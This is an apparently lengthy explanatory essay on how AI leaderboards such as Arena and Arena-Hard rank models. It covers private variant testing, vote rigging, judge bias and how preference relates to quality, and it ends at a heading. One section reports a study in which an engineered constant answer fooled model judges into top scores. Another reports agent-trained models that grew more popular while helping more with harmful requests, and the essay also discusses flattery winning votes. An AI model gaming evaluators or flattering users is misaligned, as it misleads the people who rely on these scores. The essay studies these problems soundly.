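Copying a prompt gives the prompt player nothing new, because the copy gets the same scores as the original. But a game can have many equilibria, and the usual way of choosing one favours spreading probability evenly over the options. With one prompt about letters and nine copies of a prompt about code, an even spread would give code 90% of the weight. The researchers use a measure of evenness that accounts for copies, so code and letters start with 50% each.

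They tested the method on 17 models and the 500 prompts of the original Arena-Hard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the equilibrium ranking differed from the Elo ranking by only a place or two for a few models. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. After 250 copies, the model had fallen far in the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500.

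Ignoring repeated votes protects a ranking from someone who floods it with repeated prompts, but it also discards information about what people want. If thousands of visitors ask for help with letters and a few ask for code, the repetition shows which kind of help matters to more people. Liu and colleagues recognise that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but consider it necessary when anyone can submit prompts. A company choosing a model for its own customers would probably want an average weighted by how often they make each kind of request.

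The equilibrium ratings also have practical drawbacks. They depend heavily on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, so the judge's mistakes on those prompts affect the ratings more. They also require results for every pair of models on every prompt, and benchmarks adopted anchors to avoid making that many comparisons.

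## Whether rankings stay fair as models are added, tuned and withdrawn

A model's rank on Arena depends partly on how good its answers are, but also on which other models are on the site, what visitors are asking at the time, and how many versions the developer tried before releasing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the way Arena handled these other factors favoured a few large companies. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

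Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 such variants from Meta in early 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Developers who serve their own models see every prompt those models receive, so more battles give them more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

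Arena listed 47 models as retired, but it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. Those 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly.

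Many of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that Arena was showing one of its models too rarely.

### The best of ten variants

Private testing can raise a score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten variants that each have a true score of 1500, and the standard error of each measured score is 10 points. The highest of the ten measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring variant will appear to score about 1515. With two variants the excess is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20.

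An extra 15 points is a lot at the top of the leaderboard. In late November 2026, 26 points separated first place from tenth, and 15 more would have moved the tenth model up to third.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

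New votes gradually remove the part of the excess due to luck. Suppose the winning variant has 1,000 private votes and a score that is 15 points too high by luck. If Arena keeps those votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the expected excess falls to 5 points. If it discards the private votes, the expected excess disappears at once.

Suppose the ten variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured score will then be about 22 points above the average variant's true score. On average, half of that gap is luck. The other 11 points remain however many people vote, because visitors really do prefer that variant. A competitor that can't test its variants on Arena's visitors has to guess which one they will like.

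A developer can also improve its chance of ranking first by publicly listing several near-identical models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten companies each list one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company lists five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, adding one copy moved some models' best rank up by seven places or more. The gains were largest in categories with few votes.

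As a remedy, the researchers propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose two copies of the same model score 1500 and 1510. If the developer ranked the luckier copy first, the developer's best score is 1510, and otherwise both copies get 1500. The best score averages 1505, the same as for a single copy. But a wrong ranking can lower a good model's score, so the researchers also propose ignoring the developer's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

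### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the model people could download. Arena criticised Meta for not making this clear and then tested the released version, which came 32nd.

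More votes could not have corrected the mistake, since they would only have made the experimental version's score more precise. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different version, which Arena's visitors liked much less.

### What retiring a model does to the scores

Arena can compare two models that have never been paired in a battle if they are linked through shared opponents. If the models split into two groups with no battles between them, the votes give no information about how the groups compare, because adding 100 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well. The fit also fails if one group wins every battle against the other, because a larger gap between the groups' scores always fits the votes better.

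Retiring a model removes an opponent that other models could have had in common. When Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with few shared opponents, four were ranked in the wrong positions. They did not show that Arena's own record had split into groups of models with no matches between them.

Changes in what people ask are a more likely problem. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly half, while the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A retired model keeps its results from the older prompts.

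Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on the other. Suppose the first task makes up four fifths of the prompts at the start and one fifth later:

| Period | B's win rate against D |
|---|---|
| Early prompts | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% |
| Later prompts | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% |

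If Arena retires D after the early period, the record will show that B usually wins, although D would win about two thirds of the later battles. In the simulation, retiring D halfway through also changed the order of the models that stayed.

Adding a model can also change the order of the others. In the three-model loop described earlier, A ranks above B when only those two compete, but B ranks first once C joins. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in about 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models. Including or leaving out one family of models moved others by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random also moved models, but some of the shifts were larger than random removal could explain. Benchmarks with a fixed anchor avoid the problem.

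### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of the criticism but accepts some of the recommendations.

LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The nine probably include the variants Cohere submitted for the study.

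Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, although another passage in their paper gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differed. It estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes then reduce the gain to zero. The calculation for equally good variants gives a similar gain of about 14 points.

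LMArena is right, and Hays and colleagues agree, that private testing gives no lucky advantage if the public ranking uses only new votes. But the simulated variants also differed in true strength, and new votes would not remove the gain from picking a stronger one. The size of that gain depends on how much companies' variants really differ, which outsiders can't see.

LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But because of that noise, a developer who can submit twice and publish the better score will, on average, report a higher score than one who submits once.

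**Training on Arena data.** The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% was measured on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, so LMArena says it proves nothing about human votes. The experiment still shows that developers can train for a fixed test built from Arena's prompts. It also makes a gain on the live site plausible, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

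LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from whether models with only open weights count as open. Singh and colleagues list fully open models, at 8.9% of the data, separately from models with only open weights, at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

**Unequal sampling.** LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve the site for visitors. This need not bias the scores, because the fit gives less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. But models shown less often have less precise scores, and a model with a tenth as many votes has a confidence interval about three times as wide.

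LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly. It did not answer the argument that changing prompts make old results misleading.

### The current rules

A month after the dispute, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) required a "provisional" label if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model with votes from before its release, however many variants the developer tested. This label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", a number the policy doesn't specify.

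The policy also covers cases like Maverick. A developer that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must make it public within two weeks. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

But Arena has not adopted two of the main changes that Singh and colleagues wanted, which were to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the only variant its developer tested or the best of thirty.

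Private testing is now common. In the months after its first funding round in May 2025, LMArena ran more than 400 new model evaluations, many of them under code names.

### Paying customers

Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena began selling detailed performance analyses to AI labs and other companies in September 2025. By June 2026 sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, describes the platform as free and independent in *$100M in eight months*.

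Arena has a financial reason to keep large labs satisfied, and those labs benefit from generous private testing. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers pay for their ratings. But Arena's product would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting the ranking, and none of these sources reports that a customer bought a better rank. Arena's public code and partial data make it harder to change published scores unnoticed, but outsiders can't use them to check how Arena treats unreleased models.

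### How few votes can change the order

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the top model.

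The researchers picked those two votes for their effect, and losing two at random would rarely change the ranking. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Rankings from MT-Bench votes were less sensitive to dropped votes, which the researchers attribute to its expert judges and carefully written questions. Across the leaderboards they tested, rankings from model judges were about as sensitive as those from human votes.

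Deliberate rigging takes more votes. In simulations reported in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes could move a high-ranked model by one place. Moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000, and moving low-ranked models took far fewer. Angelopoulos co-wrote the paper, so Arena knows about the risk. Its defences include bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before it publishes results.

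Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. That protects Arena's main text board, with more than 9 million votes, much better than its smaller boards for single languages or subjects. They did not test their methods on the live site.

### Luck and leaks on fixed benchmarks

When a benchmark uses fixed prompts and a model judge, visitors can't rig it and its mix of prompts doesn't drift. But the top score is still likely to be a little too high, even if nobody tests variants in private. When many models compete on the same prompts, the winner is usually a good model that the prompts also happened to suit.

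Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect. They repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's prompts, rank the models on it, and measure how far the sample's winner exceeds its own score on the full set. They then scale the average excess down, since a smaller sample is noisier than the whole benchmark. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in the top group |
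|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The top group contains the models that the test can't clearly separate from the leader. Luck accounts for about half a point or less on the two chat benchmarks with many prompts, but much more on the 50-prompt test. Halving the effect of luck takes about four times as many prompts. The correction doesn't account for changes in the judge's verdicts from run to run, private testing, or training on the test.

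Private testing should inflate scores less on a fixed benchmark than on Arena. All the variants answer the same prompts and tend to make the same mistakes, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants need the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. They recommend that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested.

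Public prompts are a bigger problem, even though an open-ended benchmark has no answer key to leak. A developer can generate many answers to the prompts, have the official judge choose the best, and train a model on those. The win rate then rises, whether or not the model has improved at anything else. The Cohere experiment shows how much a model can gain from training on similar prompts, and training on the test prompts themselves could help even more.

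Benchmark makers can keep the prompts secret, but then nobody else can repeat the test. They can also replace the prompts regularly, but scores on new prompts aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones.

### Ageing anchors and judges

As models improve, they beat an old anchor on nearly every prompt, and their win rates bunch together near 100%. The table compares two models that stay 30 Elo points apart as the weaker one's lead over the anchor grows. The last column shows roughly how many prompts it takes to tell them apart, as a multiple of the number needed with an equally strong anchor.

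| Weaker model's lead over the anchor | Its win rate | Stronger model's win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50.0% | 54.3% | 1 |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 79.0% | 1.4 |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 92.2% | 3 |
| 600 points | 96.9% | 97.4% | 9 |

An anchor 200 points behind therefore still works fairly well, but one 600 points behind is nearly useless for separating good models. The findings of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest choosing a mid-ranked current model as the replacement, even though a stronger one would last longer.

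A benchmark needs only an anchor model's stored answers, so it can continue if a company withdraws that model. The judge, however, has to assess every new model. If the judge is available only through a company's online service, that company can end the series of comparable scores by switching it off, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight judge.

Replacing the judge can change scores drastically, as using Claude 3 Opus did on the original Arena-Hard, so scores from the old and new judges don't belong on the same leaderboard.

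Judges can also fall behind the models they assess. A weaker judge may still put models in the right order, but it becomes less reliable when new models write in an unfamiliar way, as the first reasoning models did, or make mistakes it can't detect. Benchmark makers can look for this problem by having experts check a sample of verdicts with each new generation of models.

### Linking old and new versions

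When the prompts, anchor or judge change, benchmark makers can connect the two versions by running some of the same models on both. Raw win rates don't convert well, because 10 points mean much more near 90% than near 50%. It is better to turn them into Bradley-Terry scores first and then find the average shift. Suppose three models have these scores on the Elo scale:

| Model | Old version | New version | Difference |
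|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1200 | 1050 | 150 |
| Q | 1260 | 1105 | 155 |
| R | 1320 | 1175 | 145 |

The average difference is 150 points, so a new model that scores 1240 on the new version would get about 1390 on the old one. The conversion looks safe because the three differences are almost equal. If they were 90, 150 and 210, the average would be the same, but the gaps between the models' scores would differ from one version to the other, perhaps because one version gives more weight to coding. No single shift could then convert every model's score correctly.

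If only the anchor changes, comparing the old anchor with the new one can link the old scores to the new ones. Suppose a model beats the new anchor 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and the new anchor beats the old one 90% of the time (odds of 9). Multiplying the odds gives 13.5, so the model should beat the old anchor about 93% of the time. This assumes that preferences are consistent across all three models, which isn't always true.

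Arena links its old and new models continuously, through the opponents they share. It sets the overall level by fixing one model's score. In the data Huang and colleagues studied, Mixtral 8x7B was fixed at 1,114 points. That keeps the scale from drifting up or down, but it can't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts.

### What has to be run again

The work that a change causes differs a great deal between the three approaches. The figures in this table assume 100 existing models, 500 prompts, and comparisons in both orders:

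| What changes | Live votes | One anchor and a model judge | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model arrives | At least 1,000 votes on it, and a new fit for all models | 1,000 judgements | 500 judgements |
| The judge | Voters change gradually, and old votes still count | 100,000 judgements of stored answers | 50,000 judgements of stored answers |
| The anchor | Has none | 100,000 judgements of stored answers | Has none |
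| The prompts | They change every day, and retired models keep their old results | New answers from every model, then 100,000 judgements | New answers from every model, then 50,000 judgements |

At Arena-Hard's 2024 price, 100,000 judgements cost $2,000, so most organisations can afford even a complete rerun. A detailed rubric makes absolute scoring more expensive.

New prompts are harder to deal with, because a withdrawn model can't answer them. Open-weight models can still answer them if somebody has kept a copy, so they are the safest choice for linking versions of a benchmark, provided they cover a wide enough range of ability.

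## Whether a higher rank means better answers

In the neighbour example, the note to Sam mentions a baby who wakes up. If the user has no baby, the note contains a lie, but the user might still vote for it because it is short and friendly, and Sam might well turn the music down. So even for a single answer, what people prefer, what is correct and useful, and what is safe and honest can differ. Arena's votes record preference, and most model judges are meant to predict it, so treating a high rank as a sign of anything else requires further evidence.

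Some of that evidence links higher ranks to better answers. In Remeli and Hardt's tests on questions with known answers, rankings from comparisons mostly matched accuracy. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues also used 12 tests of ability to measure the progress of the ten models that AI agents had trained. This progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings.

Competition mathematics was an exception, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.30 on two contests, though with only ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. People ranked the model with the best score on one of the contests, AIME 2026, eighth of ten. In 8.6% of its answers, it reasoned for so long that it reached the length limit and the site had to ask it for a final answer. People had good reason to mark it down for this, but the contest score didn't reflect the problem.

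### A constant answer with top scores

Model judges can give top marks to a text that answers nothing. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model", a program that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Form of judgement | Null model | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
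|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Comparing with an anchor | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | Comparing with an anchor | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Scoring from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Scoring answers individually failed as badly as comparing them. On AlpacaEval, length control made the problem worse by raising the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the model's text was short.

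This can't happen by accident. Texts that merely praised themselves or asked for high marks won less than 1% of comparisons, and the researchers had to engineer a text to mislead the judge. They did this without using the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have stopped them.

They also tried two defences, and both failed. The first kept the judge's exact instructions private and published only reworded versions. With a small Llama model as judge, a text prepared using the reworded versions still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% under the real instructions. The second was a filter for unnatural text, which missed an early version of the answer that had a win rate of 76.8%.

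Arena-Hard has since moved to newer judges, but that may help only for a while. An early version of the null model's text won 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and less than 3% with two Llama judges, but texts prepared for the Llama judges won about 95%. The benchmark's makers would be better protected if they generated the answers themselves and had a person read some of them, since anyone who read ten of the null model's answers would notice that they were identical.

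### How judges weigh style against error

Honest developers don't submit null models, but their models may still benefit from a judge's bias toward certain styles. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had Arena-Hard's judge give an overall verdict and a separate verdict on each of five qualities. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated across the tested models at 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

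The figure for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. A judge that likes an answer for any reason may also praise its style. The researchers' second experiment is better evidence, because it changed one thing at a time. They took the answers of their best-scoring model, altered all of them in the same way, and measured how much of its score it lost:

- 8% when the answers became bland and repetitive;
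- 13% when each answer had one important fact wrong;
- 63% when the answers were as short as possible;
- 96% when the tone was sarcastic.

The sarcastic rewrites were deliberately obnoxious, and few users would want them either. The result for short answers is more worrying, because they lowered the model's score almost five times as much as the errors did, even though GPT-4o-mini was told to keep every factual claim when writing them. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, and a stronger judge might have caught more of the errors.

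Feuer and colleagues then compared preference scores with tests that have answer keys. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena's, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two broad collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.71 could be due to chance, so the 0.51 and 0.40 correlations are at best weak evidence of a link, though they don't rule out a moderate one.

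They also followed three models through preference training. Each cell gives the score before and after:

| Earlier training data | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

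The Magpie model more than doubled its Arena-Hard score while its knowledge score fell. The changes in instruction-following are all within the margin of error. Safety scores rose each time, but only the Magpie model's rose much. According to the paper's abstract, judges' preferences do not correlate with any of these measures, which seems slightly overstated in the case of safety. But a reader who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would expect a far better model than the other scores indicate.

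### Judges on pairs with a known answer

A judge can't penalise an error it doesn't notice. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges notice errors, using 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so style does little to help a judge tell which is right.

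Judges see each pair in both orders, and a contradictory verdict counts as wrong. A judge that tossed a coin each time would therefore score about 25%, while one that stuck to its first guess would score 50%. These are some of the results with Arena-Hard's instructions:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.1% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 21.4% | 33.1% |
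| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o was at a slight disadvantage as a judge because the wrong answers were its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when it wrote the pairs instead of GPT-4o.

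Models that reason before answering were much better judges. A model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy when solving the same questions itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. The two scores were further apart within individual subjects. For example, Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of pairs.

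Researchers still use JudgeBench, and *RTLC* (2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on it with a three-stage prompt. The best judge in the table dates from early 2025. Models have since become far better at such problems, so current judges probably score higher. But judges will still have the most trouble spotting errors on questions they can't answer themselves, and those questions are most likely to come up when comparing the newest models. JudgeBench also doesn't measure how well a judge compares letters or plans, where neither answer is simply wrong.

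### How far people agree

Human voters are the usual standard for model judges, but they often disagree with one another, and how much they disagree depends partly on what they are judging. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people can run the programs that models write, two experts agreed with each other on 83.2% of comparisons and with the original voters on 80.4% and 86.0%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), agreement on research ideas was 56.8%.

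These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Studies treat ties differently, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that agreement falls when the systems being compared are close in quality. Still, people seem to agree most where they can check the result themselves.

People can disagree about which answer is better without any of them being wrong. Reviewers checked 133 votes by visitors to *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature. They considered 73.7% of the votes clearly reasonable, 17.3% defensible but ambiguous, and 9.0% wrong.

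Much of the difference between individual raters cancels out in a ranking. *Ideation Arena* dropped half of its 105 experts at random, and the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. But averaging can't remove a difference between whole groups of raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied 10,461 comparisons of chat answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

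Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha calculates that this was partly luck. Replacing one group with the other typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points. With changes of that size, at least one model would change places 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six, 86% of the time on one of ten, and almost always on one of twenty.

Arena's top two models in late November 2026 were seven points apart, or about one percentage point in win rate. If experts replaced Arena's visitors and the shift were the same size, those two models would swap places about 35% of the time. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so model judges aren't a neutral alternative.

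### Charts, confidence and flattery

Adding confident phrasing to an answer sways model judges, especially when they compare answers. People have similar weaknesses. Hosking and colleagues (2024), cited in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and favours an assertive tone. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall, 57% when the two were nearly equal in length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

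*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voters favor presentation over correctness. Visitors to its site upload a dataset and a question, then vote between two complete analyses without knowing which models produced them. Three model judges then assessed 500 of the same pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one analysis had better figures and the other was more correct. Visitors chose the more correct analysis in 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

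With 37 pairs, the true figure for people could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The comparison also favours the judges, because they decided which report was more correct. Still, one case suggests the problem is real. A user chose the analysis of survival data with the stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other one. Two of them explained that it handled incomplete follow-up properly and did not treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Someone who makes that mistake may conclude that two treatments work equally well when there are too few data to tell.

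The evidence is mixed on whether flattery wins votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena's voters often preferred the answer that validated the user more, but the preferred answers were only slightly more likely to agree with the user when they shouldn't have. In Community Alignment, another collection of human votes, people often counted validation against an answer. Flattery seems to win votes from some people on some subjects, but it probably affects Arena's ranking less than critics fear.

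People may respond differently when choosing a companion for a longer conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to report that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to choose their assistant for useful advice.

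### Whose preferences

An average over all voters can also hide differences between groups. Petrova and colleagues asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. Each person talked with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The groups had similar numbers of votes, so chance should have moved the ranks by similar amounts. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first with people aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and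 did better with older people than with younger ones. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found large differences between groups in LMArena's votes.

Rankings also change with the task and the quality being judged. In Petrova and colleagues' study, Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. On DSArena, Claude Opus 5 led overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led in votes where people gave accuracy as a reason. Differences between languages are harder to establish because Arena's single-language leaderboards often have too few votes to separate the leading models.

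Ideally, a user would look up the ranking for people and tasks like their own, but a ranking that narrow would be less certain.

### Safety and honesty

Ordinary conversations seldom test whether a model is safe. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. When a conversation does test safety, a vote may favor the less safe model, since a visitor who asks for harmful help has a reason to prefer the model that gives it.

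RSI Arena provides some direct evidence that the models people prefer are not always safer or more honest. The model that Grok 4.7 trained ranked second of the ten agents' models in human votes after style control, but it refused only 63% of harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a safety test. NVIDIA's own chat version refused 99%. Without style control, people rated NVIDIA's version above all ten of the agents' models, but nine of the ten were more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure.

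The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to train. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's version in the next round of voting. Changes in people's ratings had no clear relation to changes on the ability tests (a correlation of −0.19). The model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained gained 68 points in voters' ratings, while its StrongREJECT score, which measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100. A model can therefore become more popular and more harmful at the same time. But this is one model of ten, and nobody had told the agents to keep their models safe, so the result doesn't show that votes usually have this effect.

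Safety tests are themselves an imperfect check. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models in several ways and found that the safest and least safe mostly kept their places. The middle of the ranking was less stable, and one model moved across nine positions. Such tests can be used to identify a dangerous model, but they are a poor guide to which of two mid-ranked models is safer.

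### The case for trusting preference

Defenders of preference rankings reply that style is part of quality. Sun and colleagues point out that people who analyse their own data often want to find the main results quickly, and good figures help them do that. With the models and other features held equal, their voters were more likely to prefer reports with more figures and tables, but not reports with more words. The model judges may give too much credit to caveats and checks that the user doesn't need.

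A higher rank based on users' preferences is convincing evidence of better answers when users can tell whether an answer works. Someone who wants a birthday poem is the best judge of it, and someone who can run a program soon finds out whether it does what they asked. The rank is much less convincing for statistical analysis or medical advice, where a user may not discover a mistake for months.

Another reply is that regression can hold style constant. With style control, NVIDIA's chat version and the best agent's model scored about the same in RSI Arena's second round, at 1,054 and 1,061. But in 65 extra direct comparisons, some with web search, people chose NVIDIA's version 39 times and the agent's model 18 times. Both results can be right, because a person choosing a model gets its style along with its content.

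Regression can also adjust only for features that someone has measured. Arena can count headings and has tried adding emotional tone, but these measures don't show whether an answer invented a detail, such as the baby in the note. Tuning a model for conversation can evidently raise its rank considerably. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which was tuned this way, ranked 30 places above the downloadable version.

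The broadest defence of preference rankings is that preference is the right target for a product people choose. Results from RSI Arena partly support this. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained typically gave answers of 61 tokens, and people rated it last. After training on their votes, its typical answer grew to 508 tokens, and its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. The votes showed its developer that users wanted fuller answers.

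People are imperfect judges of what helps them. In an experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people's sense of how well they had done correlated only 0.41 with their actual scores. Those who did best with an AI's help tended to do worse without it afterwards. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that people's preferences among AI partners did not depend significantly on how well the partners performed. Both experiments used set tasks with a score, which are quite different from ordinary chat. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites further work in which flattering assistants misled people solving problems.

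Votes are a reasonable goal for a company that only wants people to pick its model, but not for a hospital choosing a model for its patients or a researcher who wants to know whether models are getting better at helping people.

### Outcomes that would test the link

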